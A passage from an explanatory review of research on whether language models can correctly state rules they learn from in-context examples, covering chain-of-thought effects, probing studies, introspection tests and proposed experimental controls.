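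The gap also shrank when models had more help stating rules. With five solved problems at the start of the prompt, GPT-4o correctly stated 63% of the rules for lists of three, up from 46%, while its accuracy on new cases stayed at 76%. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 8,000 list problems, it correctly stated 89% of the rules for lists of five and correctly answered 82% of new cases. A model that can learn to state the rules this well isn't limited to copying, though neither result shows what the models were doing before they had this help.

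Copying is also a poor explanation for some of the ArticulateRules results. Moving "lizard" from first to second place barely changes a string but reverses its label under the rule "starts with lizard". A model that copied the label of the most similar string would often get such cases wrong. After training on labels, GPT-3 classified altered strings for this kind of rule with 100% accuracy but never stated the rule. Copying is more plausible where the right answer already appears among the examples, as in the conditional weapon task in *HERO'S JOURNEY*.

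### Answering directly and reasoning in words

The second explanation is that a model has one way of producing an answer directly and another, weaker way of working out a rule in words. If so, making the model state a rule first could lower its accuracy, as may have happened to GPT-4 in the "wudsy" task. Accuracy did fall for GPT-4o in MIRAGE. On lists of three, it answered 76% of new cases correctly when it replied directly and 56% when it had to state a rule and apply it. It stated the correct rule 46% of the time in both conditions.

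Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *The Curse of CoT*. (They are not the group that built the *HERO'S JOURNEY* games.) "CoT" stands for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave 16 models 8,594 problems from nine datasets, including the List Functions and MiniSCAN tasks on which GPT-4 had trouble applying its own rules. Each model saw the same examples whether it answered directly or reasoned first, and the examples contained no written reasoning.

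Models were on average 5.1 percentage points more accurate when they answered directly than when they wrote out their reasoning first. This was a relative gain of 20.4%, so average accuracy must have been about 30% for direct answers and 25% with reasoning. On the two datasets where the researchers varied the number of examples, from 3 to 15, the difference grew with more examples.

Part of the loss came from putting text between the examples and the answer. In one experiment, six models recited up to eight Shakespeare sonnets, or counted down from a number as high as 400, before they answered. Accuracy generally fell as this irrelevant text got longer. In another, the researchers removed the conclusion from a model's own reasoning and placed the remaining text before the examples. This restored much of the lost accuracy, but direct answers were still more accurate.

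The content of the reasoning mattered too. On two of the datasets, models did worse after writing real reasoning than after writing irrelevant text, even when the irrelevant text was longer.

Models also sometimes gave correct answers that their own reasoning could not have produced. In one list problem, the true rule was to keep everything after the first zero. Llama 3.1 405B instead wrote a Python function that looks for numbers smaller than the one before them. For the new list [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93], this function returns [89, 21, 53, 40], but the model still gave the correct answer, [53, 40, 93].

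To estimate how common this is, Zheng and colleagues sorted the correct answers that models gave after written reasoning. They counted explicit reasoning as successful if the model inferred the correct rule, and implicit reasoning as successful if the model also answered the case correctly when asked directly. Answers with only implicit success outnumbered those with only explicit success by 7.5 to 1 on List Functions and 3.6 to 1 on MiniSCAN. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a process like direct answering often produces the correct answer despite faulty reasoning.

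"Implicit" success in these ratios means only that the model gave the right answer in a separate conversation, so the ratios don't measure two processes at work in the same reply. If a case is so easy that many wrong rules give the right answer, the model will tend to answer it correctly both ways, whichever process it uses. The standards also differed. On List Functions, a stated rule had to give the correct output for all the available inputs, while a direct answer had to be correct for only one.

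On MiniSCAN, models answered 16.7% of cases correctly with written reasoning. In separate tests, they both inferred the correct rule and applied the true rule when given it in only 5.3% of cases. If these tests are a fair guide, finding the right rule and applying it can explain only about a third of the correct answers.

### Reasoning models and hidden game rules

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, studied statements alone. They showed models records of games and asked for the rules. Each game mixed ordinary rules with special ones that the researchers had invented. Here is one of each kind from every game:

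| Game | Ordinary rule | Special rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | a piece moves any number of squares diagonally | a piece moves any number of squares in a straight line, then exactly two vertically |
| Texas Hold'em | a flush beats a straight | cards of alternating colours count as a straight |
| Dice | three of a kind beats any pair | a prime total beats everything, even three of a kind |
| Blackjack | a total of exactly 21 wins | a prime total wins, even above 21 |

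The researchers compared four reasoning models with four others, using GPT-4o to judge whether each stated rule matched the true one. Most models stated more than 90% of the ordinary rules correctly. The reasoning models did consistently worse on the special rules. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stated the special chess rule in the table correctly 55–65% of the time, while the reasoning models did so less than 25% of the time.

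The high scores on ordinary rules may come more from memory than from induction, because a model has already learned in training that a flush beats a straight. The special rules may be hard to identify from a short record. A piece that moves one square sideways and then two vertically lands where a knight could, so that move fits both the special rule and an ordinary one. The record shows each piece at least three times, which may not be enough to rule out every alternative.

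The comparison also involved different models, not the same models with and without reasoning. Jin and colleagues used 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so size may explain some of the difference. Size is a weaker objection for OpenAI's o3, which also did worse than GPT-4o, but those two models differ in ways other than reasoning.

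Jin and colleagues then examined failed reasoning from three of the models. The most common error in every game was misplaced arithmetic, such as treating card suits as numbers, which accounted for 40–61% of failures, depending on the game and the model. The researchers tried to correct this with a template for proposing and checking rules, worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. With all three, the reasoning models improved on the special rules and in most games outperformed the models without reasoning. The harm from reasoning therefore seems to depend on how a model reasons.

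Jin and colleagues also argue mathematically that error must first fall and then rise as a model takes more steps. In their account, each step shrinks the existing error and adds some random noise. But the conclusion doesn't follow in the simplest case, where every step has the same effect. Let b be the squared error at the start, ρ the factor by which a step shrinks the error, and v the squared error that its noise adds. The expected squared error after N steps is then

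E(N) = c + (b − c)ρ²ᴺ, where c = v / (1 − ρ²).

With ρ between 0 and 1, this moves steadily towards c without reversing. For example, if b = 1, c = 0.04 and ρ = 0.6, the error falls from 1 to 0.39, 0.16 and 0.08 over the first three steps and keeps falling. The claim that long reasoning does harm therefore rests on the experiments.

Those experiments give mixed results even for models of the same generation. On three datasets in *The Curse of CoT*, the full-size DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% with long written reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 26.5% with direct answers. Two other reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, averaged 18.7% and 13.5%.

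Nobody appears to have repeated either study with reasoning models released in 2026. However, *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B played compositional weapon games much better after proposing several rules and checking them against the examples. Reasoning in words may have worked less well in the two studies only because earlier models did it badly.

### Information that doesn't reach the words

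The third explanation is that the model's internal vectors may contain information about the rule that the model never states. A *vector* is a long list of numbers, and each layer produces one for every token as the model reads a prompt.

In *Distributed Rule Vectors Is a Key Mechanism in Large Language Models' In-Context Learning* (2024), Bowen Zheng and colleagues argue that when a rule can be worked out only from several examples together, the model forms a separate *rule vector* at the answer to each example, and all of these vectors contribute to the output. Earlier work had suggested that a model sums up the task in a single "task vector", which researchers could copy into a prompt without examples to make the model perform the task. Zheng and colleagues argue that no such single vector exists for rules of this kind.

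A rule spread out like this could determine a label without the model assembling the rule in one place. That might make the rule hard to state, but this is conjecture, since the model might just as well combine the same vectors when it writes a sentence.

A more common way to look for unspoken information is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the model's internal vectors. Most probes are linear, like the classifier that Sherburn and colleagues suspect fine-tuning added to GPT-3. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, compared probes with models' own answers. The task was to answer three yes/no questions about a user's request:

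- Does it need information from an outside source?
- Does it need any calculation or other processing?
- Does it change something, such as a booking or a payment?

For example, finding this month's utility bills and paying the largest one involves all three. For each question, the researchers trained a probe on 1,600 labelled requests, using the model's internal vectors from just before it began to reply. They also explained the categories to the model, gave it four labelled examples, and asked it to classify each request in words. The test used 920 new requests, and a request counted as correct only if all three answers were right.

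| Model | Probes | Answers in words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 54.4% |

For Llama, the probes were right and the stated answer was wrong on 29.6% of requests, while the reverse was true on 3.6%. Most of the gap came from the question about outside information, where the probe scored 97% and Llama's stated answers scored 79%. Both scored at least 98% on whether a request changes something.

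These figures overstate how much information the models had but did not express in their answers, because the probes were trained on 400 times as many labelled requests as the prompt contained. A simple classifier trained on the same 1,600 requests, using only their words and letter sequences, scored 86%, which was 18 points higher than Llama's answers. Only the remaining 8 points of the 26-point gap clearly depended on information in Llama's internal vectors.

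Better evidence that the probes picked up more than wording comes from 220 requests written to be misleading, such as one that mentions "current stock" but already gives the number asked for. Llama's probes scored 60% on these requests, while three classifiers that used only the text scored between 36% and 39%.

Another important difference from the lizard task is that the prompt explained the categories, so the models didn't have to learn a hidden rule from examples. The result shows that a probe can do better than a model's answers, but it is only indirect evidence about why models misstate rules they have learned in context.

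### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use to make decisions. Suppose a model labels strings by whether they contain the letter z, and the true rule is "contains lizard". The model's internal vectors probably record which words are in the string, because processing text requires that information. A researcher could therefore train a probe that detects "lizard" almost perfectly. But the model would still label "zebra goat crow ant hen" True, because its labels depend on the z.

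The training labels specify which information the probe should detect, but the model had to work this out without them. One check is to train a second probe to detect another word, such as "river", in the same prompts. If it does just as well, the first probe's success shows that the vectors record the words in the string, but not that the model has identified "lizard" as the one that matters.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the labels. Choo and colleagues did not do this, and they say their experiments don't test whether models use the information the probes detect. The Brown University thesis came closer, because altering a small Llama model's internal activity sometimes reversed its label without changing its stated rule. But that doesn't show that the altered activity amounted to a rule.

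### How to tell the explanations apart

No single experiment decides among the three explanations, but some results would favour one over the others:

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Labels change near swapped examples, although the rule stays the same | the model copies from similar examples |
| The stated rule becomes correct once the model checks several candidates against the examples | the model reasons poorly in words |
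| An internal signal produces correct labels without any examples in the prompt, but the model still can't state the rule | the model holds the rule but can't express it |

In the lizard task, a tester could start by swapping half the examples for new ones that identify the rule equally well. If the model copies from the examples, its errors should change when they do. If it uses one rule throughout, nearly all its labels should stay the same.

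If the labels do stay the same but the model states the wrong rule, the tester could ask it to write down ten candidate rules, apply each to the examples and choose the best. If it now states the rule correctly, its earlier mistake probably came from how it searched for a rule to state. If "contains lizard" never appears among the candidates, the model may be unable to express what its labels depend on.

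The last test requires access to the model's internals. The tester would copy the relevant vectors from the prompt with examples into a prompt without them, then ask for labels in one conversation and the rule in another. This keeps the model from working out the rule again from the examples. If it labels new strings correctly but can't state that "lizard" matters, the vectors carry enough information for the labels but not in a form that the model can put into words.

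The tester would also need a control, because unfamiliar internal activity might disrupt the model too much for it to answer a question. The tester could copy vectors for a rule that the model normally states correctly, perhaps "contains a digit". If the model can still state that rule, disruption is unlikely to explain why it can't state the other.

Li and colleagues couldn't run such a test on their strongest models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, because the developers don't give outsiders access to the internals, and the open models they tried were poor at finding rules. Atkinson and colleagues have since examined the layers of Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Researchers could run all three tests on such models using the same set of rules, if the models can first label examples accurately according to those rules.

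## Does a correct statement show self-knowledge?

A model that labels by "contains lizard" and states that rule has described its labels correctly. But it could have done so without any knowledge of itself:

1. The prompt contains the labelled examples.
2. The examples rule out every candidate rule except the true one.
3. Any capable reader can therefore work out the true rule without knowing anything about the model.
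4. The model is a capable reader too, so it can do the same when someone asks for the rule.
5. If the model also labels by the true rule, the rule it works out will describe its labels.

The second premise is that the examples identify the rule, which a fair test of learning requires. The better they identify it, the less a correct statement shows about the model.

A model may work out the rule once and use the result for both the labels and the statement, as Loo and colleagues suggested for GPT-4. But a model that analysed the examples twice, in two unrelated ways, would give the same correct statement, so the statement alone doesn't show which happened. Someone who only wants to predict the labels may not care. But it matters when the model labels by some other rule, because a statement based only on the examples will then be wrong about the labels.

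### What counts as introspection

In an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Owain Evans, one of the ArticulateRules researchers, defined introspection as the ability to report accurately on facts about oneself that neither the training data nor the prompt fully specifies. Someone who predicts what they'll order at a restaurant by remembering past orders isn't introspecting in this sense, because a friend with the same information could make the same prediction.

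This definition excludes most correct statements in experiments on rules learned from examples. The prompt determines only the true rule, not the rule the model uses, but anyone who expects a capable model to learn a simple rule can guess that the two are the same. For example, an outsider with the prompt could have written all of GPT-4's correct statements on ArticulateRules. The definition would still include a statement from a model whose examples point to "lizard" but which labels by the letter z and says so.

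A model can appear to have self-knowledge when it is only using information in the input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examines an experiment in which researchers labeled sentences according to a model's own internal activity. Given some of these labels in its prompt, the model predicted the labels of new sentences well, which seemed to show that it had access to that activity. However, in one version of the task, a simple classifier given only the input did at least as well. In another, the labels still came from the model's activity but were unrelated to what the sentences meant, and the model did little better than it would have by always giving the more common label.

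### Why failure can be more informative

A model can state the rule correctly either by knowing which rule it uses or by inferring the rule from the examples. Sherburn and colleagues therefore call success on their test necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. A wrong statement suggests that neither self-knowledge nor the examples were enough.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model knows its own rule. If it does, it states the rule correctly 95% of the time. If it doesn't, it still does so 80% of the time by analysing the examples. After a correct statement, the probability that the model has self-knowledge is

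0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%,

and after a wrong one it is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%.

The correct statement hardly raises the probability that the model has self-knowledge, though the wrong one lowers it a lot. These effects depend on how easily the model can find the rule in the examples. If a model without self-knowledge could find it only 5% of the time, a correct statement would raise the probability to 95%.

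A model with self-knowledge can also be marked wrong. It may word its rule badly or misread the question, or the grader may reject a good answer. Suppose these problems cause 40% of otherwise correct statements to be marked wrong. The success rates then fall to 57% and 48%, and a statement marked wrong lowers the probability of self-knowledge only from 50% to about 45%.

A model can misread the question by taking "you" to mean language models in general. Evans points out that pre-training rewards a model for predicting text that others wrote, so it may answer from what it has read about language models instead of from its own states. In his experiments, models were very bad at predicting their own behaviour until the researchers fine-tuned them for it.

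A tester can check for some of these problems by asking in more than one way. For instance, GPT-4's wrong statements on its hardest ArticulateRules template are only weak evidence that it had no access to the rule, because it always picked the right option when given two to choose from.

### Comparing the model with an outsider

The simplest control is to give a second model the same examples and ask it for the rule. If it succeeds as often as the first, the first model could have succeeded without self-knowledge. If the second model does worse, it may just be worse at finding rules. The tester can check this by swapping the models' roles and seeing whether each model describes itself better than the other describes it.

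The lizard task is poorly suited to this comparison, because two good models will usually label by the same rule. Evans makes the same point with the question "What is one plus one?" All models give the same answer, so any of them can predict another's answer by doing the sum.

*Looking Inward* therefore used questions without a right answer, such as which number comes next in a random sequence. The researchers fine-tuned one model to predict properties of its own answers, such as whether the number would be even, and a second model to predict the same properties of the first model's answers. They trained on six kinds of question and tested on six others. As Evans and Filan discuss, models generally predicted their own answers better than other models could, with GPT-3.5 a possible exception, but their predictions were far from perfect.

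In another control, the second model sees only new strings and the labels the first model gave them, not the original examples. It can then discover that the first model labels by the letter z, even if the true rule is about lizards. If its description fits those labels as well as the first model's own statement does, that statement contains nothing an observer couldn't learn from the labels. Spangher and colleagues similarly had a second model infer instructions from labels.

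The number of labels affects the result, so the tester should repeat the comparison with several label counts. With three labels, the second model has very little evidence, but with three thousand it may describe the first model better than the first model can describe itself.

### When the model labels by another rule

A sharper control uses a case where the examples and the model's labels point to different rules. Suppose that 64 examples identify "contains lizard". They include several False strings with a z, such as "zebra goat crow ant hen", so they exclude the rule "contains the letter z". The model nevertheless gives these labels to 40 new strings:

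| New strings | Number | Labelled True |
|---|---|---|
| contain "lizard" | 10 | 10 |
| contain a z but not "lizard" | 10 | 9 |
| contain neither | 20 | 0 |

The rule "contains the letter z" predicts 39 of the 40 labels, and "contains lizard" predicts 31. The model is therefore using the rule about z, but someone who read only the examples would expect the rule about lizards.

The tester then asks two questions in separate conversations, each with the same 64 examples: which rule explains the labels in the prompt, and which rule would best predict the labels the model itself would give to new strings.

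| Rule given for the prompt's labels | Rule given for its own labels | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "lizard" | "lizard" | the model describes the examples and doesn't know how it labels |
| "lizard" | letter z | the model knows that its labels depart from the examples |
| letter z | letter z | the model may know its own rule, or may misread the examples the same way each time |

A model that answers "lizard" and then "letter z" gives the best evidence of self-knowledge, because a correct analysis of the examples would not lead it to expect labels based on z. One such pair of answers could be luck, so the tester should repeat the test with other words and letters. The tester should also give a second model the same examples and ask it how the first model would label inputs.

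If the model gives the letter z both times, its second answer is accurate but hard to interpret. The model may have concluded from the examples that z matters, labelled accordingly, and reached that conclusion again when asked. *Can LLMs Introspect?* mentions a philosophical view on which people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. On that view, the second answer might count as a kind of self-knowledge, even though the model doesn't need to inspect its own processing to give it.

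Models that label by a rule their examples exclude may be hard to find. An easier test uses examples that fit both rules equally well, so the prompt doesn't determine which rule the model will use. Random guessing between the two rules would be right for at least 16 of 20 such prompts only 0.6% of the time. But models may share a preference for whole words over single letters, and a second model could then predict the first model's rule from its own preference. The most useful prompts are therefore those where the two models label by different rules.

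### Changing how the model labels

Researchers can also change a model's internal labelling process without changing the prompt. If they fine-tune a model to label by z instead of by "lizard", and its stated rule changes to match, the examples in the prompt can't explain that change. In the Brown University thesis, however, internal changes that reversed a small model's label did not change its stated rule.

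Results on other tasks are more favourable. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, models could report decision weights that they had learned through fine-tuning. *Can LLMs Introspect?* says the experiment had strong controls against models inferring the weights from the input, but notes that the reports may come from the models' stored knowledge about themselves rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens.

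*Introspective Coupling* (2026) studies models that learn to explain their behaviour from a fixed set of explanations, while the training also changes that behaviour. The models' explanations came to match the changed behaviour better than the fixed explanations did, even though nothing in the training described the change.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains several models to explain a target model, including what happens when researchers replace part of the target's internal activity or remove part of its input. A copy of the target learned to explain the target better than other models did, including more capable ones. However, the training changes the copy, so it is explaining an earlier version of itself.

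A changed statement is convincing only if it names the new rule. Some models can report that researchers have altered their internal activity, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* found that these models often gave the same report when only the prompt was odd. They may have detected something unusual without identifying it. In the lizard task, a model that switches from "contains lizard" to a random rule after an internal change may only be confused. The change may also have altered how the model reads the examples, so the tester should ask again which rule explains the prompt's labels.

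The evidence so far is mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that models can have special access to their own states on some tasks, but not universally or reliably. For example, it cites a finding that models judged their own temperature setting no better than they judged other models' settings.

### Whether an explanation helps an observer

Models often decide by criteria that aren't in the prompt at all. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one such decision helps an observer predict its next one. For example:

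1. A model reads a patient's profile, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar patient whose profile differs in one or two features, such as age.
3. Five predictor models see both profiles and the first answer, and predict the model's answer for the second patient. They do this once with the explanation and once without.
4. The model answers for the second patient, and the researchers check the predictions.

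The study used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets covered medical and business questions, such as whether an employee will leave a company. The seventh contained dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit.

Explanations helped for every model. For Qwen 3 32B, they raised the predictors' average accuracy from 71.18% to 81.44%. Mayne and colleagues divide such a gain by the largest gain possible:

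(81.44 − 71.18) / (100 − 71.18) ≈ 35.6%.

The explanations closed about a third of the gap to perfect prediction. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or from 11.0% to 36.5% of the gap.

These are averages, and some explanations misled the predictors. For 5–15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading them. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

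#### Explanations written by other models

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
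| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better than those from other models in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points before rounding. But the other models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the same gain, so another model could have supplied most of the useful information.

Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage could come from models reading their own written reasoning, which other models couldn't see. That can't explain the advantage of the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning first. In a LessWrong post about the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues also suggest that models may have learned facts about themselves during training, which would be a simpler explanation than introspection.

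The comparison is also weak because the replacement explanation was the other model's account of its own answer, not an attempt to explain the first model. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. When the employee's education and time at the company both increased, the two models gave different answers. Each explanation may have expressed what that model believes about employees. Such a belief would help predict the model's answers better than another model's belief would, even if the model had never examined how it decides. A stronger control would show the other model many of the first model's answers and ask it to explain them.

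#### How this differs from learning a rule

In these tests, the prompt described a single case and contained no labelled examples, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. Much of that is common knowledge, and a doctor or another language model could also guess that age matters in heart disease. The tests also had no known rule to compare with the explanation. An explanation had to help only with a similar case, and in a separate test with Qwen 3 32B the gain shrank as the cases became less alike. The results therefore don't show how often models can state a complete rule they learned from examples.

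The same measure could still be used in the lizard task. If the model labels by the true rule, a predictor that reads the examples can already predict nearly every label, so a correct statement can improve its predictions very little. The model that labels by z is a better test. A predictor that relies on the examples gets 31 of its 40 labels right. Adding the statement "contains the letter z" would raise this to 39, cutting the errors from 9 to 1, or by 89%. Adding "contains lizard" would not improve the predictions, although it is the true rule.
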